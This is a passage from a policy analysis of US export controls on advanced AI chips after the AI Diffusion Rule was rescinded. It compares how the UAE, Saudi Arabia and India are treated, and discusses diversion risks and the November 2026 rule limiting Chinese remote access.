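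BIS also advised sellers to check when a new customer was incorporated and who owned it, and to get a signed statement from the data centre that it could run the equipment. BIS recommended visiting the site or hiring an independent auditor. These checks would help against a shell company with a rented address, but less against a real data centre company that bought more chips than it installed, as Megaspeed allegedly did, unless the seller returned later to count the chips.

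The second document dealt with chips used to train AI models for Chinese companies. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new policy statement from BIS (2025) updated those opinions but kept that position. A licence might be necessary only if a company knew that a model for a customer from China or another arms-embargoed country would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

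This applied both to a seller supplying a cloud provider and to a cloud provider that changed how it used chips it already had. An American who helped with the training might need a licence too. Companies could not avoid the requirement by deliberately remaining ignorant. BIS could also restrict a foreign company's access to US exports by putting it on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if the company had broken no rule.

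The AI Diffusion Rule set conditions on renting chips for training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but the policy statement set no minimum size for a model. BIS could therefore act even over a small model built for a Chinese military intelligence agency. But a supplier would usually find it easier to estimate the size of a training run than to learn what the finished model was for. The policy statement also covered only training, although BIS's press release mentioned inference as well.

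The third document, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), warned that advanced Chinese chips, including specific Huawei Ascend models, had probably been developed or made in violation of US export controls. General Prohibition 10 forbids companies to deal in an item when they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. The warning made it harder for companies to claim that they did not know, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*.

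BIS softened the wording of this warning. According to early summaries of the announcement, BIS said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, but the guidance itself and the later press release refer to the "risks" of using them. The warning addressed the companies' argument that restrictions on American chips would drive buyers to Huawei, but it did nothing to keep Nvidia chips out of China. BIS issued it on the day it dropped the caps that, by the companies' argument, would have driven buyers to Huawei.

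### From judging countries to judging transactions

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the buyer's country and headquarters determined whether a large order needed a licence and whether a cap applied. In its guidance, BIS instead asked sellers to check each order for signs of diversion. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance* describes this as a shift from broad licensing to more granular enforcement.

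Such signs are better evidence about a buyer than its nationality is. A Swiss hospital with a suitable computer room shows none of them, while a month-old trading company in an exempt allied country might show several. But where no licence was required, the seller now judged the buyer, and would lose the sale if it found a problem.

A Mumbai drug company, for example, reportedly sent AI servers to Russia. BIS advised sellers to ask whether a customer's order fitted its line of business, and thousands of AI chips are an odd purchase for a drug company, so a careful seller might have refused. But a seller who accepted the company's explanation could ship the servers to India without BIS knowing, and there was no longer a cap to limit how many chips could be diverted.

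BIS still judged countries after rescinding the rule. One of the eleven warning signs was an address in a country to which exports already needed a licence, a category that included the UAE and Saudi Arabia but not India. The advice on checking customers also applied especially to those outside Country Group A:1, which includes India but neither Gulf state. The seller had to check a large order from Abu Dhabi or Riyadh before officials reviewed the licence application, but BIS relied on the seller alone to check the same order from Mumbai.

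## How has the US judged diversion risk in these countries without caps?

Since May 2025 the United States has treated the UAE, Saudi Arabia and India in three different ways. It negotiated with the two Gulf states over individual purchases, then in July 2026 let the Emirati government and a short list of companies buy advanced chips without a licence or a quantity limit. Saudi buyers still need licences, but ordinary Indian buyers do not. In November 2026 BIS named five countries where it saw an unusually high risk of diversion, and the list included none of these three.

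### The Gulf agreements of May 2025

During Trump's tour of the Gulf, the United States and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI and semiconductors, and American technology companies announced many deals with Saudi, Emirati and Qatari partners. The main local buyers were G42 and Humain, the company leading Saudi Arabia's AI plans. The UAE promised to align its security regulations with American ones and to make what BIS calls "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure. The promise on security regulations bears on diversion, but the investments give the United States no information about where chips go.

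Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule did not release any chips to the Gulf, because both countries had needed licences since 2023. Just Security reports that approvals moved slowly for about six months. The Commerce Department reportedly authorised sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. The State Department hinted at concerns about transferring sensitive technology to the country, and members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about its relationship with China. Worries about diversion and disputes over investment therefore delayed the same licences, and an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed.

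In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, to G42 and Humain, with "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Humain had received at least some of its chips by December. G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size by July 2026.

### How large were the approvals?

It is unclear whether each company could buy 35,000 chips or they had to share that number. Just Security says the approved chips could fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country, which suggests 35,000 each. With half as many, each data centre would have nearly 6 kilowatts per chip, far more than a Blackwell chip normally uses, even with cooling.

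The table converts the approvals, and the larger numbers the companies had hoped for, into TPP and multiples of the 790 million cap. It uses 36,000 TPP for a B200 and 60,000 for a GB300, both Blackwell chips.

| Number of chips | If all were B200s | If all were GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| 17,500 (half of the approved number) | 630 million TPP, 0.8 caps | 1,050 million TPP, 1.3 caps |
| 35,000 (the approved number) | 1,260 million TPP, 1.6 caps | 2,100 million TPP, 2.7 caps |
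| 100,000 (what G42 had sought per year) | 3,600 million TPP, 4.6 caps | 6,000 million TPP, 7.6 caps |
| 600,000 (what Humain had advertised over three years) | 21,600 million TPP, 27 caps | 36,000 million TPP, 46 caps |

If each company could buy 35,000 chips, a single decision allowed each country more computing power than its cap would have allowed in three years. However, companies of this size would probably have sought national validated status under the AI Diffusion Rule, so the limit for that status is a better comparison than the cap. A company with that status could have installed up to 1,582.5 million TPP in one country by the end of 2025. An order of 35,000 B200s would have fitted within that limit, as would the same number of GB300s from the second quarter of 2026.

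The first approvals were thus close to what BIS could have allowed under the rule it had dropped. The companies wanted far more chips. Even if Humain's 600,000 chips were all B200s, they would have been more than four times the 2027 limit for a validated end user.

### The UAE rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which includes close American allies, through a regulation that took effect the same day (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). The regulation also let the Emirati government and approved companies use a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization for some military items, satellites and other sensitive goods.

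Moving the UAE out of D:4 would by itself have ended the licence requirement for chips, since BIS was enforcing that requirement only against countries in certain D columns and exempted those in A:5. BIS chose to keep enforcing it for the UAE, with exceptions for these buyers:

- Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
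- G42 and Core42, its cloud computing business;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Any other company in the UAE still needed a licence. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) notes that some press coverage described advanced computing hardware as licence-free for the whole country. The Reuters story *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) correctly reports that the change covers only the government and approved companies.

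The American companies also gained a good deal. The July rule has no equivalent of the 7% limit on universal validated end users, so Microsoft or Oracle can build as much there as electricity, customers and the supply of chips allow.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS must tell the company within another five days. The July rule has no list of conditions comparable to the long one published for validated status. For the exception covering military and other sensitive goods, BIS said it would consider an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record", but it gave no separate standard for chips.

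MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company, is not on the list. BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX but did not say why.

### What did BIS say about diversion from the UAE?

In January 2025 BIS put the UAE in the middle tier without publishing any finding about it. BIS published one in the July 2026 rule, calling the UAE "a regional leader" in controlling trade in sensitive goods. BIS also said it kept an export control officer there and worked with the authorities to stop illicit buyers from exploiting the country's favourable status and transport links.

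These facts are relevant, but BIS gave no numbers to support them. It did not report how many shipments the Emiratis had stopped, how many data centres the American officer had visited, or whether anyone had counted the chips already delivered to G42. Being a "regional leader" is also a modest standard for joining a group that includes Germany and Japan.

BIS gave at least as much space to the political relationship. It cited the UAE's cooperation against Iran and Iran's allies, its role in the recent American operation against Iran, its status as a major defence partner since September 2024, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. BIS had used a similar mixture of reasons to pick the 18 exempt allies. None of the political reasons shows that an Emirati company would refuse a Chinese customer.

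The provision on G42 deals more directly with who controls the chips. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and BIS wrote that the companies would have to apply again if they had not become US companies by then. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that US investors will own most of G42.

American ownership could reduce diversion, because US officials can put more pressure on an American company and learn more about its operations. The effect depends on what "become U.S. companies" means, which BIS did not define. If American funds buy most of the shares but the same managers run the same data centres in Abu Dhabi, the chips will be about as easy to divert as before. G42's earlier separation from Chinese companies is some reason for caution, since its Chinese holdings reportedly went to another company overseen by G42's chair, Sheikh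 Tahnoon.

BIS also, oddly, let G42 buy chips without a licence for almost nine months before G42 had to change its ownership. If the change never happens, the United States can stop further sales, but G42 will keep whatever it has bought.

Just Security writes that companies like G42 can now buy millions of chips and build huge data centres "at home and abroad", without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments. The United States had imposed those conditions through licences that G42 no longer needs. But the approval covers only chips sent to or within the UAE. If G42 wanted to move them to Saudi Arabia or Singapore, it would have to follow the rules for those countries, and sending them to China would still be illegal.

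### Saudi Arabia and Israel

Saudi Arabia remains in D:4, so Humain and every other Saudi buyer must still get American approval for advanced chips. Saudi Arabia has no counterpart to the list of approved Emirati companies.

Diversion risk does not easily explain this difference. Before 2025, there was less public evidence against Saudi Arabia than against the UAE, where suspicion had centred on the company that BIS has now exempted. The July rule's references to Iran and defence cooperation suggest instead that Washington wanted to reward a government that had supported it in a war. Just Security doubts that a rule favouring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel can last, and expects both to seek similar terms.

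For Israel, that comparison holds for military and other sensitive goods but not for ordinary chip purchases, because Israel's place in A:6 exempts it from the chip licence requirement. In July 2026, a start-up in Tel Aviv could import advanced chips without a US licence, while a start-up in Dubai that was not on the list needed one. The Emirati exemption mainly benefits a few very large buyers.

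### India without a licence or a cap

Of the three countries, India got the easiest terms for ordinary buyers. Its exemption is based on the country groups BIS placed it in in 2011 and 2018, and does not depend on a purchase agreement or investment pledge. Reliance or a Mumbai hospital can order any number of Nvidia chips, and BIS has no routine opportunity to review the buyer first.

Chinese-owned companies in India are an exception, since the headquarters test applies everywhere. But Quartz (2026) describes concern that Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to buy Blackwell chips without the required licences after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. This could also have worked in India, where sellers likewise had to find out who owned the customer.

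India could have lost its exemption in 2026, when press reports described a draft rule that would again have required licences to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. The Commerce Department denied that it was reviving the AI Diffusion Rule. That denial is compatible with the reports, because a worldwide licence requirement does not need tiers or caps. The draft rule would have changed a great deal for Indian buyers but little for Saudi buyers, who already needed licences.

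BIS took a different course in November. It removed the worldwide requirement from the regulations and added licence requirements for particular countries instead.

### The five countries BIS named

The interim final rule of November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS describes as countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". BIS was much less explicit in January 2025, when it declined to single out any country in the middle tier.

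It also fits the known cases better than the tiers did. The biggest alleged diversions ran through Singapore, Malaysia and, according to Bloomberg, Thailand. Traders had also named Indonesia as a route to Hong Kong. Brazil is harder to explain because it does not appear in any of the large cases. Officials may have expected smugglers to move there, since Carnegie had predicted in 2025 that controls on Southeast Asia might push smuggling towards Latin America.

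Carnegie had mentioned India in the same prediction, and the servers reportedly sent from Mumbai to Russia were a larger re-export than any publicly linked to Brazil. If BIS was trying to anticipate the next diversion route, the case for listing India was at least as strong as the case for listing Brazil.

BIS may still add India, since the Secretary of Commerce can designate further countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. An Indian company planning a data centre for 2028 therefore faces no cap, but it can't be sure of being able to buy chips without a licence.

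Companies headquartered in the United States or owned by an American parent do not need the new licence in the five countries as long as the exporter meets reporting requirements. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. The July rule has no such reporting condition for the listed companies in the UAE. BIS will receive regular reports on chips sent to Microsoft in Singapore, which already has to answer to American authorities, while G42 can receive chips in Abu Dhabi without a similar report.

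### A limit on renting chips to Chinese companies

The November rule also closed much of the gap in export law on remote access. Anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. BIS will review applications case by case.

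Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s, or 200 GB300s. That is 1.5% of the old country cap and less than half of what one buyer could have received in a year under the low-volume exception. DeepSeek reportedly trained V3 on a cluster of H800s totalling roughly 32 million TPP. Renting a similar cluster to a Chinese company would therefore require a licence now, though it would not have under the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

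The new threshold is also easier to apply, because a cloud provider knows how many chips it has rented out, whereas the number of operations in a training run depends on how long and how efficiently the customer runs it.

According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share resources and work as a unified whole. A Chinese developer could still try to rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. Training one model across them would be slow and awkward, but the developer could easily split inference among them, because separate copies of a finished model do not need to exchange much data.

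The requirement also covers chips already in a data centre if the owner later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit. Data centres already doing so had 90 days from 19 November to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media companies.

BIS put the new limit on remote access in part 744 of its regulations, which controls particular uses and users. It had warned in July that a place on the Emirati list did not override the controls in that part. G42 can therefore buy chips without a licence but needs one to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

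Just Security had warned in July that exempting G42 would remove the limits on Chinese remote access, because those limits were conditions in export licences. The criticism was fair at the time, and the November rule addresses much of it. But the rule does not restore a way for BIS to identify customers, such as the lists that national validated companies would have had to submit. The data centre must now investigate its customers' ownership and apply for a licence if it finds a Chinese parent, so BIS could receive no application to review if the provider is careless or dishonest.

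### Evidence of diversion since May 2025

The cases that have come to light since the rescission mainly involve Southeast Asia. They include the shipments in the Supermicro indictment, the chips missing from Megaspeed's sites and the servers that Malaysia seized. BIS's choice of countries in November reflects the same pattern.

There is little evidence either way about the Gulf. Epoch AI's list includes no Emirati or Saudi company, but few Blackwell chips had reached either country by the end of 2025. A better test will come when G42 has received tens of thousands of them. The war with Iran may complicate that test, because Iranian drones and missiles have hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and it could be difficult to tell after an attack whether a missing server was destroyed or sold.

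India's record may extend slightly into this period, since the small shipments that C4ADS traced to China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia continued into 2025. BIS does not review ordinary sales to India, so a larger diversion could go unnoticed for longer there than in Saudi Arabia.

### Critics in Congress and the administration's answers

Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the UAE rule on the day BIS released it and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it and its national security risks. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story carried by ChinaTechNews, attributes the interest in MGX to the company's $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, made using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a firm affiliated with the Trump family.

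Just Security raises a related concern about G42. It reports that Sheikh Tahnoon paid half a billion dollars for part of a cryptocurrency business that the Trump family started with the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. The November 2025 chip approvals came after the purchase.

The financial ties make the approvals weaker evidence about diversion. If a disinterested official had exempted G42, that would suggest the United States had examined the company and was satisfied. Here, an observer cannot rule out that other interests mattered more. This sequence does not prove that the payments influenced either decision, and the administration had other reasons to favour the UAE, including its help against Iran.

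BIS stressed in its announcement that the UAE had reaffirmed its investment commitments. In the rule, it cited the UAE's trade controls and its own officer in the country. The controls and the officer are relevant to diversion, unlike the investment commitments, but none of these reasons explains why MGX in particular should expect a favourable review.

Just Security also objects that Washington got little in return, because the UAE seems to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The promise about G42's ownership is the main exception. Validated status under the AI Diffusion Rule would have required much more of G42.

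Republicans received the November rule more warmly. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said it "sends a message to the CCP", according to IANS's *US targets China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats were meanwhile seeking records on whether officials had mishandled an investigation into Megaspeed. That dispute is about enforcement in Singapore, but it also matters for the Gulf, because how well an exemption for trusted companies works depends on the government's willingness to investigate them.

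### Bilateral deals compared with caps

The table sets the methods side by side. The first two belonged to the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced.

| Method | What officials must judge | Who decides | What they can check | How predictable it is for buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence under a country cap | Whether a buyer is safe, until the country reaches its cap | BIS | Each application and a running total | Published limit to the end of 2027 |
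| Validated status | Whether a company can keep control of its chips | BIS and three other departments | Reports twice a year, customer lists for national companies, records on site | Published conditions and limits |
| Individual licences (Saudi Arabia) | Whether a particular sale is safe | US officials, case by case | Whatever the licence conditions allow | Low, as the delays of 2025 showed |
| Approved list (UAE) | Whether a company deserves an exemption | The Commerce Secretary, after consulting two other officials | Mainly what BIS's officer and the Emirati authorities can find | High for listed companies, though G42's approval expires in April 2027 |
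| No licence (India) | Nothing before an ordinary sale | The seller | The seller's records, usually afterwards | High, unless BIS adds India to its list |

Unlike a cap, the Emirati exemption does not limit how many chips smugglers could divert. If G42 installed 500,000 H100-equivalents and 1% leaked, the loss would be 5,000, the same as if smugglers took 10% of a full 50,000-chip country cap. Losses would stay that low only if the United States is right to trust G42 to prevent diversion, and it gave up its licence conditions when the number of chips could grow most.

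The case for a bilateral deal is that officials can concentrate on the few companies that will own most of the chips. They can negotiate conditions that suit a company's weaknesses, such as its Chinese shareholders or suppliers, which a uniform cap does not address. Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42 worked this way, and so, apparently, did the licences of November 2025. The July rule is a weaker version, because it keeps the focus on a few companies but drops most of the conditions.

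Bilateral deals also let Washington trade access to chips for other benefits, which can distort its judgment about risk. The UAE could offer investment on a scale few countries can match. A poorer country with honest customs officers and no Chinese partners might be a safer destination, but it would have much less to offer. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, such a country would at least have known its cap in advance and could have raised it by giving assurances about export controls.

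Authority over these decisions has also shifted. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS staff review licences and inspect data centres, so they are the most likely to know where chips have gone missing, though the White House and the Treasury may have good reasons to take charge.

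Neither Gulf government can be sure its present terms will last. BIS has warned that it may lower the export control status of countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, and the UAE could now lose a high status. Saudi Arabia can hope for an exemption like the UAE's, but BIS has not published what the Saudis would have to do to get one.
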